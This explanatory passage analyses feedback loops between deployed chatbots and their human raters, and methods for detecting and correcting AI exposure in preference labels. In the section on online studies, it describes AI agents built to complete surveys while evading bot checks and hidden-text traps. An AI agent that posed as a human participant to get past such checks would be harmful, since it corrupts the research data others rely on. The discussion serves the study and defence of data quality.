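In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning, where theorists had usually treated the data as fixed. They call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. *Performativity* here means a deployed model's influence on the data later used to train or test it.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower prediction error when each is tested on the data it produces. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error and doesn't imply that people are better off.

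Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 62.5% is stable because it makes the chance exactly 62.5%. A forecast of 66.7% is too high, since the chance rises only to 63.3%, but its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.2333 against 0.2344) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

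Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error "steering" and contrast it with "learning." By the same logic, a developer could make its reward model more accurate by making raters' choices more uniform.

At a stable point, retraining alone would not reveal that a better model exists, because the new data are consistent with the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes cases in which retraining converges on the model with the largest error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) constructs forecasts that match the outcomes they cause but explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

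Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it reaches a single stable point if the training penalty changes smoothly and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly, compared with how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from its best fit. If any of these conditions fails, the model may keep changing with each retraining. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between forecasting 1 and 0.

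### Adding a stable signal

The convergence condition restricts the theory to models with a weak influence on people, which may not describe a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows for a strong influence by assuming more about its form. He divides people's average judgement into two parts:

average judgement = s + β × deployed score

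The *stable signal*, s, is the part of the judgements that does not depend on which model is deployed. The *feedback strength*, β (beta), is how far judgements move for each unit of the deployed model's score. This β is not the training penalty λ. Hardt gives the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Here s comes from the video's quality. The site displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer.

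If training minimises squared error, the best single prediction of a varying quantity is its average. Retraining therefore makes the average judgement the new score:

f(next) = s + βf

At a stable point the score no longer changes, so f = s + βf, which gives f = s/(1 - β). Subtracting f = s + βf from the equation above shows that each round multiplies the difference between the score and the stable point by β. The difference shrinks in size whenever β is between -1 and 1.

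The scores and feedback strengths in the following examples are invented. Let s be 0.2 for headings and β be 0.5, and suppose the model starts out neutral about headings, with a score of 0. Successive rounds give scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, approaching 0.4. Half of that 0.4 comes from the model's own influence. But when the deployed score is 0.4, people's average judgement is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.4, so a developer who checked the model against fresh judgements would find no error. Laimann gave a similar warning about categories that people have grown to fit.

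If people turn against the model's habits, as some seem to have done with "delve", β is negative. With s still at 0.2 and β at -0.5, the first three scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15, and they approach 0.133, alternating above and below it. This final score understates how much people would like headings without the model's influence.

Hardt points out that even a weak signal eventually determines the result of repeated retraining. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on its own ranking and 10% on quality, the ranking still settles on quality. But it could take a long time, because with β at 0.9 each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance. About 23% of the starting distance would be left after 14 rounds, the number of stages in Llama 2's data collection.

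### Controlling stronger feedback

If β is 1, the score for headings rises by 0.2 every round without limit. If β is 1.5, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.95, and each increase is larger than the last.

A developer can prevent this with *regularisation*, which here means a penalty on large scores. Training then minimises the squared error plus δ (delta) times the square of the score. The best new score is the average judgement divided by 1 + δ:

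f(next) = (s + βf)/(1 + δ)

Each round now multiplies the remaining distance by β/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty makes that distance shrink however strong the feedback is. With β at 1.5 and δ at 1, the scores are 0.1, 0.175 and 0.231, approaching 0.4. In general, the stable point is s/(1 + δ - β).

The final score depends on the developer's choice of δ. If δ were 2 instead of 1, the score would settle at 0.133 instead of 0.4. Hardt accepts this and concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not their absolute scores. He proves a similar result for a developer who rescales all the scores to the same overall size after each round.

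In preference training, however, the size of a score matters as well as the ranking. If λ is 0.1 and the starting model uses headings in half its answers, the formula for how training enlarges a preference gives headings in 79% of answers for a score advantage of 0.133, and in 98% for an advantage of 0.4.

The developer could offset the smaller scores by using a smaller λ. If the model then produced as many headings as before, regularisation would have done little to weaken the feedback, because people respond to the text they read and never see the scores.

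### How ornate phrasing could overtake accuracy

So far β has been the same for everything the model scores, which is unlikely to be true of chatbot answers. A rater can often check a fact against the world, but her sense of good phrasing probably depends more on what she is used to reading. Reactions to particular words also seem to differ, as with "delve" and "significant".

Suppose people care much more about accuracy than about ornate phrasing, so s is 0.4 for accuracy and 0.1 for phrasing. Let β be 0.2 for accuracy and 0.85 for phrasing, and start both scores at 0. These numbers are invented too.

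| Round | Score for accuracy | Score for ornate phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.319 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Stable point | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Accuracy stays ahead for eight rounds and then falls behind. A developer who stopped checking after the fourth round would have good reason to think it would stay ahead. The final ranking is the reverse of the one people would give without the model's influence, although their stable signal never changed.

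Hardt's equations allow for this. He notes that when feedback is unequal, the stable point need not align with the stable signal, so his conclusion that the ranking is preserved depends on feedback being roughly equal.

Regularisation can restore the order in this example. With δ at 0.5, accuracy settles at 0.31 and ornate phrasing at 0.15. Any δ above about 0.07 restores the order, because smaller deployed scores weaken the model's influence and the final scores depend more on s. But this works only if smaller scores also reduce how much ornate phrasing people see.

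### Recovering the feedback strength from two retraining steps

A developer who kept the scores from three successive models, and so from two retraining steps, could work out both β and s. Each change in the score is β times the one before. If the three scores are f0, f1 and f2, then:

β = (f2 - f1)/(f1 - f0)

s = f1 - βf0

For headings, the first three scores were 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so β is 0.5 and s is 0.2. Any three consecutive later scores give the same values, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the scores to settle. If training included a penalty δ, Hardt shows that the developer has to multiply both values by 1 + δ.

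Once the scores have settled, the method no longer works, because both changes are zero. Even before that, it needs precise measurements, whereas Hardt's proof assumes unlimited data. If each new score came from 10,000 choices between answers that differed only in their headings, chance would typically move it by about 0.02. An estimate of β from the first three scores would typically be off by about 0.14. Once the scores reached 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, the error would be about 0.57, which is larger than β.

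A more serious problem arises if s changes. Suppose the model has no influence, so β is 0, but fashion moves s from 0.2 in one round to 0.3 in the next. The scores are again 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and the formula again gives a β of 0.5. Now suppose that β is 0.5, but s falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, and the formula gives a β of 0. Collecting more labels would make both estimates more precise but would not correct them.

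Hardt acknowledges that if s moves, successive changes no longer identify β unless the developer knows something about how s moves. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) argue that in practice the data usually reflect both a response to the deployed model and an outside shift, and they model the data as a mixture of the two. To separate them, a developer would need further evidence, for example from comparable people who had been using a different model.

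Data from working products do not show that s stays constant. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of a chat model improved over many rounds in production, tested reward models on batches of labels collected after their training data. The reward models predicted about 55–60% of choices in one kind of chat data and 50–55% in data from interactive conversations. Guessing would get 50%. People's preferences may have shifted between batches, or the conversations may be hard to judge, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

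### From scores to pairwise labels

Hardt begins with judgements that are numbers, such as minutes of watching, while most preference labels record only which of two answers won. He shows that the same equation holds for yes-or-no outcomes if the model's influence acts on their log-odds, the scale on which Bradley-Terry scores are measured. To apply this to preference labels, let f be the score advantage of an answer with a heading over the same answer without one. Then:

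P(heading preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s + βf)))

Retraining a Bradley-Terry reward model on these choices again gives f(next) = s + βf. With s at 0.2 and β at 0.5, raters choose the heading 55% of the time in the first round, 57% in the second and 59% in the third, approaching 60%. The arithmetic of the earlier examples therefore still applies, including the reversal and the recovery of β.

The weak point is the assumption that people's judgements move in proportion to the score. The reward model affects raters through a language model that the developer has trained to score highly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, warn that a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the language model, which generally breaks the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues.

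Once a model uses headings in 98% of its answers, a higher score can hardly make them more common. Heading use therefore rises steeply with the score at first and then levels off, which can give one population two different stable points.

As an invented example, suppose s is only 0.02. A model that always used headings would add 0.3 to the log-odds of raters choosing them, a model that never did would subtract 0.3, and the effect would vary linearly in between. The developer uses a λ of 0.1 and starts each round of training from a version that uses headings half the time. If the first public release uses headings in 50% of its answers, later models use them in 55%, 62% and 72%, and the figure eventually reaches about 95%. If the first release uses them in only 30%, later models use them in 27% and then 23%, and the figure settles near 10%. The stable signal is positive in both cases, but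 the first release determines whether the use of headings rises or falls.

Hardt's proofs do not cover this case, because people's response, measured in log-odds, is not linear. A strong enough stable signal can still overcome the model's influence, so a larger s would remove the second outcome. With s at 0.05, for instance, both starting points lead to a model that nearly always uses headings.

Hardt also assumes that each round's data still cover everything the model scores. This assumption becomes less realistic once a strong habit leaves raters with few contrasting answers to compare.

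The basic equation assumes that developers train only on new labels, but they may also keep old ones. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of preference training on small models and got the best results by pooling the labels from every round. Their rater was a larger reward model whose preferences never changed, so its old labels were as valid as its new ones. If raters do change, pooling mainly slows the loop. If the developer in the first headings example gives equal weight to judgements from all rounds, the scores are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.275 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, but they still approach 0.4.

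### Whether a stable signal exists

Hardt assumes that part of people's judgement does not depend on the model, but on Hacking's account of moving targets, there need not be such a part.

Hardt allows s to vary over time. If the feedback is weak enough or the penalty strong enough, the effect of the starting scores still disappears over time, and the scores settle if s does. If s keeps changing, the scores follow it and may never settle. But in his equations, s takes the same values whichever model came first. In Hacking's loops, earlier classifications move the target, so the starting point could have a permanent effect.

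In the extreme case, s is 0 and β is 1, so f(next) = f, and people come to like each feature exactly as much as the model already favours it. Retraining would then leave every score unchanged, preserving whatever the first model happened to favour.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a fuller version with no fixed signal. In each round, simulated users pick their favourites from a model's outputs. When they choose between two outputs, they follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer trains the next model on those picks, and the users' preferences then drift towards the new model's typical output.

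The model and its users can therefore settle at many possible resting points, in each of which the model produces a single kind of output and users like exactly that kind. Wei and colleagues prove that they will end up at such a point if the model already produces little else and users already nearly agree. Adding enough data from a fixed outside source in every round leaves only one resting point, regardless of where the model and users start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) also finds that outside data can stabilise training when users differ from one another but don't change.

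Wei and colleagues also ran the loop on an image generator that could draw ten kinds of object. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% of the images were of aeroplanes after 20 rounds. The images also shifted towards cats when users started with a preference for them. In both cases, the mix of objects stayed nearly even when 90% of the training images came from a balanced collection of real photographs.

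This experiment is weaker evidence than the proofs. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so they kept most of their original taste. Users who never changed their minds would also have pushed the model towards aeroplanes or cats. The condition that guarantees a single resting point is also extremely conservative. At the experiment's settings, it requires the users' picks to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. They made up 10%, so the guarantee does not cover the result with real photographs.

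A developer can't tell from either theory which kind of rater it has. A stable signal is plausible for some features because something besides taste constrains the judgement. Whether code runs doesn't depend on a rater's taste, and a wrong date stays wrong however often a chatbot repeats it. Such facts play the same role as the virus in Tsou's HIV example. No similar fact constrains a preference between two poems about a goldfish. The follow-up by Kirk and colleagues suggests that some preferences last for at least two years, but the models people used in the meantime may still have influenced them.

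A stable signal may also be undesirable. If people choose the longer answer when in doubt, and would do so even if they had never seen a chatbot, that habit is part of s, and a perfect estimate of s would include it.

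## How to detect AI exposure in preference data

To estimate feedback strength, a developer needs to compare raters who have had different amounts or kinds of contact with AI. The labels alone seldom show that contact, because a choice of A over B looks the same whether the rater read both answers carefully or asked a chatbot to decide.

### Four kinds of exposure

| Kind of exposure | Example | Trace |
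|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A rater gives both answers to a chatbot and submits its choice | Labels that match a chatbot's unusually closely, and sometimes pasted text or implausible speed |
| AI suggestion | The labelling page marks one answer as the likely winner | Labels closer to the suggestion than those of people who did not see it |
| Habits from earlier AI use | A rater likes bullet points because she reads them all day in chatbot answers | Nothing in a single label, but possibly a difference between groups with different exposure |
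| AI-written answers | Both answers come from the developer's own models | Nothing in the label, but the developer's records show who or what wrote each answer |

A single label can involve all four. AI-written answers are the easiest to identify, at least for a developer that generated them, but their effect on raters is hard to measure because nearly every rater sees them. To measure it, the developer would have to add human-written answers to some comparisons.

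Software that detects AI prose looks for patterns in wording, so it's no use on a label that is only a letter or a number. The software can help if raters also explain their choices in writing, but a rater may have made the choice herself and asked a chatbot only to word the explanation. Repeating questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for finding labels with no preference behind them, wouldn't reliably reveal that a rater let a chatbot choose, because a chatbot's choices can be consistent too.

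### What researchers have seen in online studies

Most of the evidence on delegation comes from academic surveys and crowd work, in which many people do small online tasks for pay. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM pollution" to mean the involvement of large language models (LLMs) in studies meant to measure human responses. Some participants get help with part of a task, such as translation or wording, while others hand the whole study to an AI agent that can operate a web browser. People may also behave differently because they expect AI to be involved or because they have used it before.

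In one of Rilla and colleagues' pilot studies on Prolific, 45% of participants copied text, pasted text or did both on a page with an open-ended question. The researchers tracked only copying and pasting. Some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot, and the researchers quote one from their lab's studies that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But a participant might also copy a question into a dictionary or paste an answer she had drafted elsewhere, so the 45% isn't an estimate of how many participants delegated their answers to a chatbot. The researchers present the case as an illustration rather than a finding.

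The main study blocked pasting and added more checks. Of the participants, 4.7% tried to copy or paste, 2.7% got a low score from a service that estimates whether a visitor is human, and 1.6% (16 people) included a word from hidden text that only software should have read. Only two of those 16 also had a low score, so either check alone would have missed most of the people the other flagged. A few participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

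In a September 2026 follow-up, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each and compared the results with answers from 3,242 Americans. Three of the agents used freely available models and ran on the researchers' own computer, at no cost beyond the machine and its electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, while human participants received £0.75. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine.

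Written answers separated the agents from people best. Ratings from 0 to 10, such as how much someone trusts AI, separated them much less, and a preference label is more like a rating than a written answer. This is a reason to ask raters for a few written explanations even if the developer trains only on their choices. However, the researchers measured how far each agent's average answer was from the human average, which doesn't show how reliably anyone could identify a single response. They tested only one survey and did not tune the agents to resemble people.

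Researchers who collect data from crowd workers often have to rely on their own impressions to detect LLM use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 100 of the 155 respondents had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed LLM use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These figures don't measure how many workers used LLMs, and some researchers may not have looked for it.

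The 44 researchers most often identified AI use by an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, with 28 mentioning each. Only five used detection software. Twenty-five excluded suspect responses, 17 rejected the workers' submissions and six kept the responses without special treatment. Rejecting work because of its style is risky now that people are picking up chatbots' vocabulary, since a worker who learned to say "delve" from ChatGPT could lose her pay for a paragraph she wrote herself.

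### The dispute over how common it is

Estimates of AI use vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used LLMs for open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* likewise puts reported use near one third in text-heavy crowd work. Most of the disagreement is over a separate category, agents that complete whole surveys.

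In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a paper about an AI agent he had built to answer surveys. The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform, which checks a participant's identity, device and history. They accuse Westwood and others of failing to distinguish between people who get help from an LLM, agents that a person sends to a survey, and agents that operate on a platform by themselves. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their group includes a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company.

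*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, but no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of simple bots than of LLMs. Differences in quality among human respondents were several times as important as the flagged responses. The study also found signs that people used LLMs to help them answer, especially on open-ended or difficult questions.

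Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for this study and built its detection tool. In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and noted that outsiders cannot check the tool. Rothschild and colleagues had similarly criticized Westwood for not releasing his agent's code.

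*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) used different tests and found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed the AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online failures could be due to inattention, since online participants may be more careless than people in a laboratory. Both studies found few apparent agents on some platforms.

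On this evidence, agents are probably rare on the better platforms, while AI help with writing is common. Neither figure applies directly to preference labels. Raters don't have to write anything to choose between two answers, so they have less need of a chatbot. But reading two long answers on an unfamiliar subject is tedious, and a chatbot can do it in seconds.

### Why many flagged raters may be innocent

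How far a developer can trust its checks also depends on how common delegation is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters delegate, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It flags 90 raters who delegated and 45 who did not, so a third of the flagged raters were flagged wrongly.

If only 1% delegated, the same check would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so about 85% of those flagged would be innocent. If 34% delegated, only about one in ten of those flagged would be innocent. How likely it is that a flagged rater delegated therefore depends on how common delegation is on that platform.

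If the 2.4% false-alarm rate also applied online, people who had answered for themselves would account for up to two in five of the failures that Chen, Urminsky and colleagues report on the best platform, and at most about one in 17 on the worst.

A developer can still estimate how many raters delegate without knowing which ones they are. In the first example, the check flags 13.5% of raters. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives:

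share who delegate = (0.135 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.10

This works only if the developer knows both rates for its own raters. Researchers usually measure these rates on agents they have chosen and people they can watch, so either could be quite different in real work.

A second check would reduce false accusations if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Flagging only the raters who fail both would catch 81 of the 100 who delegated and wrongly accuse two or three others. But checks that respond to the same thing, such as unusually fast work, will tend to make the same mistakes.

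### Scoring what people share beyond the AI's answer

A common way to find poor raters is to check who disagrees with the others, but this may miss raters who delegate their work to a chatbot. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a study of text classification, LLMs' agreement with human coders closely tracked the coders' agreement with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A developer that kept the raters who agreed most with its experts might therefore favour those who used a chatbot.

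*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) proposes a method that needs only the raters' labels and some labels from an LLM. It is a form of *peer prediction*, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the correct answers.

Counting agreements alone would reward the wrong behaviour. If 95% of comments are harmless, a worker who marks every comment "not toxic" will agree with nearly everyone. An older version of peer prediction avoids this by subtracting how often two workers' labels match on different questions, since those matches can't come from judging the same thing. But workers who copy from the same chatbot will agree more on the same question than on different ones, so they can still score well.

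Zhang and colleagues therefore take the LLM's answer into account:

1. The developer has an LLM label the questions and groups them by its answer, for example all the pairs for which it preferred A.
2. Within a group, the method compares a rater's label with that of another rater, picked at random, on the same question. The first rater gains a point if they match.
3. It then compares her label with the other rater's label on a different question from the same group. She loses a point if they match.
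4. It averages the results over many such comparisons, weighting each group by its share of the questions.

On a scale with several options, two labels count as a match if they occur together within the group more often than expected by chance.

This example uses invented numbers and only the pairs for which the LLM chose A. A rater who copies the LLM always answers A. If another rater chose A for 70% of these pairs, the two agree 70% of the time on the same question and 70% of the time on different questions, so the copier's score is zero. If two raters instead judge for themselves, each might choose A 70% of the time, and they might agree on 75% of the pairs. On different questions they would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so their score is 0.17 (0.75 − 0.58). That score comes from something both raters noticed that the LLM's answer did not reveal.

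The method assumes that, once the LLM's answer is known, two people's labels have more in common with each other than a copied label has with a person's label or another copied label. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five LLMs and found that it generally held if the developer used the same model as the people who copied. In their preference data, GPT-4's labels at first had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other. After they controlled for a second, independent set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels had more in common.

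The method's guarantee covers raters who copy or guess on some or all questions. It would cover every possible strategy only if the developer's LLM labels accounted for nearly everything that copied labels share with each other and with people's honest judgements, and the data did not meet that condition. The method therefore offers less protection when raters form a view and then combine it with a chatbot's advice.

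To test detection, the researchers used 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each labelled by four people recruited through Prolific. They replaced some of the raters with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often each method scored a real rater above a simulated one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The new method averaged 85%, and the best of four alternatives averaged 70%. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, the new method was only one or two percentage points better than the best alternative.

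An average of 85% is still too low to accuse individual raters with confidence. If the scores of real raters and cheats followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of real raters would catch only about 43% of cheats. If 10% of raters cheated, about half of those flagged would be innocent.

The test also treated all the original raters as honest, although some may already have been cheating. When few raters cheat, or the cheaters use many different LLMs, older methods can do as well or better. The five LLMs, including GPT-4 and several small models, are now old. If a newer model predicts people's choices more closely, two honest raters might have less in common beyond what the model predicts.

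The method can also give a low score to a rater who has never asked a chatbot to judge for her. If her taste has come to match the LLM's, she will choose what it chooses, and her score will be close to zero. Conversely, raters who have all picked up a liking for headings from some other chatbot could score well, because they share a preference that the developer's LLM doesn't predict. A developer therefore can't tell from the score whether the raters' shared judgement is their own or came from earlier models.

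### When the page suggests an answer

Sometimes the developer or researcher shows people the AI's opinion along with the question. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how much this changes labels in an experiment with 410 people. In the main part of the experiment, participants read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. They marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or pressure from family, each excerpt contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

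One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three forms: a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the page. Each person worked under only one condition.

When participants did not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority's choices matched 40% of them. When participants saw them, the match rose to 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Participants evidently did not discount the suggestions much when they knew that AI had made them. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The group without suggestions found people basing vaccine decisions on data in four excerpts, while the group that saw the plain list found this in 19.

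The rate at which all five people agreed with GPT-4 rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Some of this agreement came from showing everyone the same suggestions, although researchers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of reliable data. GPT-4 also looked much more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the labels it had helped to produce. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

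The suggestions might have improved some labels by pointing out themes that people had missed. Participants who saw them felt they understood the task better but did no better on questions that checked their understanding. They were no faster either, though they also had to spend time rating the suggestions. The study used crowd workers and a difficult classification task, so experts choosing between two chatbot answers might rely on suggestions less.

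A developer can use the same design to detect the effect of its own suggestions, by hiding them on a random selection of comparisons and seeing how much the labels change. Without comparisons where the suggestions are hidden, it can't tell a rater who followed the suggestion from one who would have made the same choice anyway.

### AI help as part of the design

Some developers report using AI throughout the labelling process. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs of answers and used 26 million of them to train a family of reward models. Liu and colleagues call their labelling process "human annotation", although it also involved LLMs. Before people labelled a pair, an LLM wrote down what kind of task it was, which qualities the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair. Human annotators checked and edited these notes, then made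 the final choice. They could consult search engines and LLM assistants but were not allowed to rely entirely on an LLM. For code, they had an LLM run it and check the result.

The developers then used the human labels, which they call gold, as examples for a group of LLMs that produced a larger set of silver labels. They trained the reward model on the silver labels and tested it against the gold ones. They repeated this eight times and built up about a million pairs. In a second stage, LLMs and reward models processed tens of millions more pairs without human labelling.

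Liu and colleagues report that their best model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, and that both the human labels and the careful procedure contributed. AI help may well have made the labels better for training reward models. But a gold label can't serve as a sample of human judgement unexposed to AI, because an LLM had already proposed how the annotator should judge the pair. Readers of the paper can learn this without a detector because it describes the procedure, but someone who received the data described only as "human-verified" would have no way of knowing.

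### Measuring habits

A rater who has grown used to chatbot prose breaks no rule and makes her own choices, so her work doesn't look suspicious. Rilla and colleagues, in their 2025 article, expect earlier AI use to make some people write more like chatbots and others avoid doing so. A developer therefore has to measure raters' AI exposure separately and check whether labels differ with exposure, because it can't rely on finding a single pattern.

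The cheapest way to detect AI exposure is to ask raters how much they use AI. In a 2026 study by Rilla and colleagues, for instance, people rated how often they use AI from 0 ("I never use AI") to 10 ("I use AI all the time"). Such a question covers every product a person uses, but two people who answer 7 may mean very different amounts. Raters may also play down their use if they think they could lose work over it. These errors can make the measured difference between heavy users and other raters smaller than the real one. Suppose half of all raters are heavy users, and heavy users choose bullet points 10 percentage points more often than the rest. If a fifth of each group gives the wrong answer about its use, the measured gap is 6 points.

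Usage logs are more exact. They can show when someone used a chatbot, for how long, and which style of answer they read. But the logs are private, so a developer would need each rater's consent. They also normally cover only one company's products, and they leave out the AI text people read in emails and on websites and the phrases people pick up from colleagues.

Even with perfect logs, researchers could not tell whether AI use had changed anyone's taste, because people who already liked bullet points may enjoy chatbots more and use them more often. Only randomised exposure, as in the month-long test of taste suggested earlier, deals with this problem directly. If the groups' labels then differed by more than chance would explain, the assigned style would be the cause, whatever the volunteers had used before.

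Such an experiment would need about 4,400 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53% at the usual 5% significance level. In practice it would need more, because labels from the same person tend to resemble one another. The result would be a group average, so it would not identify which raters had changed.

The three measures work best together. A developer could ask all its raters about their AI use, check the answers against logs from those who agree to share them, and run a smaller experiment to test whether exposure changes labels.

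A developer could also look for habits that raters form while labelling. The raters in Zhang and colleagues' preference data judged about 180 pairs each on average, and so read about 360 AI-written answers. If the developer shows the pairs in a random order, it can compare how people judge the same pair early and late in their work. A growing preference for headings would suggest that labelling had changed the raters, although tired raters might also choose whichever answer is easier to scan.

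## How to correct preference data for AI exposure

A developer that finds AI exposure in its labels has to decide whether it wants the choices its raters would have made without AI help in the task, or the choices they would have made if they had never used AI. These can differ a lot, because a rater who judges every pair without AI help may still have spent three years reading chatbot prose, which may have shaped her preferences.

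A developer can often estimate how AI help during rating affects raters' judgments, because it can have some raters work without help. It may have no comparison group for estimating the effect of raters' earlier exposure to AI. Of the people Kirk and colleagues traced in 2025, only 2.1% had never used a language model, and even they had probably read text that other people wrote with one.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) studies the same problem in systems whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. In its simulated example, about half of all cases turn out badly at first. Once a model warns people about the riskiest cases and they act on the warnings, only about one case in 33 does. If the developer retrains the model on these data, it learns to rate the risky cases as safe, so the warnings stop and the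 bad outcomes return.

Boeken and colleagues call the difference between outcomes with and without the system *performative bias*. They prove that data collected while the system is in use can't reveal this bias without further assumptions or measurements. Similarly, a developer can't work out what unexposed raters would choose just by buying more labels from exposed raters.

### Subtracting delegated labels

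Delegation is the easiest kind of exposure to correct. Let π (pi) be the share of labels that raters delegated, q the rate at which the AI chooses answer A, and p the rate at which raters choose A when they judge for themselves. The observed rate is a mixture:

observed = (1 - π)p + πq

Rearranging gives the correction:

p = (observed - πq)/(1 - π)

If 62% of labels favour A, raters delegated 20% of the labels to the AI, and the AI chooses A 80% of the time, then p, the share of the raters' own labels that favour A, is (0.62 - 0.16)/0.80, or 57.5%. This correction reduces the Bradley-Terry score gap from 0.49 to 0.30.

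The result is sensitive to π. If raters delegated 10% of the labels, p would be 60%, and at 30% it would be 54.3%. Training would enlarge this difference. At λ = 0.1, a model that started from even odds would write answers like A 98% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second. An error in q matters less. With π at 20%, overestimating q by 10 points makes p 2.5 points too low.

To estimate q, the developer can give a sample of the pairs to the chatbots its raters are most likely to use, much as Zhang and colleagues did to detect copying. Estimating π is harder, and a figure from one group of raters may be badly wrong for another. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran small surveys with 250 people in total and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Suspected LLM use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They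 couldn't confirm who had used an LLM, and they studied people who got help with written answers, not raters who let an LLM choose for them.

If a developer used 80% for both π and q in the example, the formula would give a p of -10%. An impossible result like this shows that at least one input or assumption is wrong, but a believable result doesn't show that they are all right.

Preventing participants from delegating their work to LLMs would be better than correcting for it, but developers can't count on a rule against it. Xu and Malkin detected no LLM use among 50 Prolific participants asked to avoid AI, but use on Prolific was already low without the request. Rilla and colleagues cite a study of another task in which up to 24% of participants used LLMs despite being asked not to. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell.

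A developer could avoid estimating π and q by having people label a random sample of the pairs under supervision, with no chatbot available. If 57% of these labels favour A and 62% of the ordinary labels for the same pairs do, the developer can subtract 5 points from the overall rate. With 1,000 supervised labels, the sampling error in the 57% would typically be about 1.6 points. People may also judge more carefully when someone is watching, so supervision itself could explain part of the 5-point gap.

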